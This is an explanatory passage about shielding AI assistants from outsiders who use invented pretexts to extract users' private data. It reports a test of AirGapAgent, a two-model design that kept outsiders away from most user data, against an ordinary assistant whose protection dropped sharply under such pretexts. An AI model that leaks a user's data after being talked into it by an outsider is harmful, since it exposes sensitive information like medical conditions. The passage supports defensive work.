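One defence is to give the part of the assistant that talks to outsiders only the information it needs. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues at Google tested this in 2024 with AirGapAgent, which uses two models. The first has access to the task and all the user's data, but not the outsider's messages, and selects the data the task requires. The second talks to the outsider and has access only to that selection. When an outsider invented a situation to justify asking for more, the share of data that an ordinary Gemini assistant protected fell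 from 94 to 45 per cent, while AirGapAgent protected 97 per cent.

This works best when the task is clear from the start. To book a hotel, the assistant might request a ground-floor room without saying why the woman wants one. But if the hotel asks whether she has any medical needs, somebody has to decide whether to tell it about her seizures. The assistant could leave the choice to her each time, but if it asks too often, she may start approving requests without reading them.
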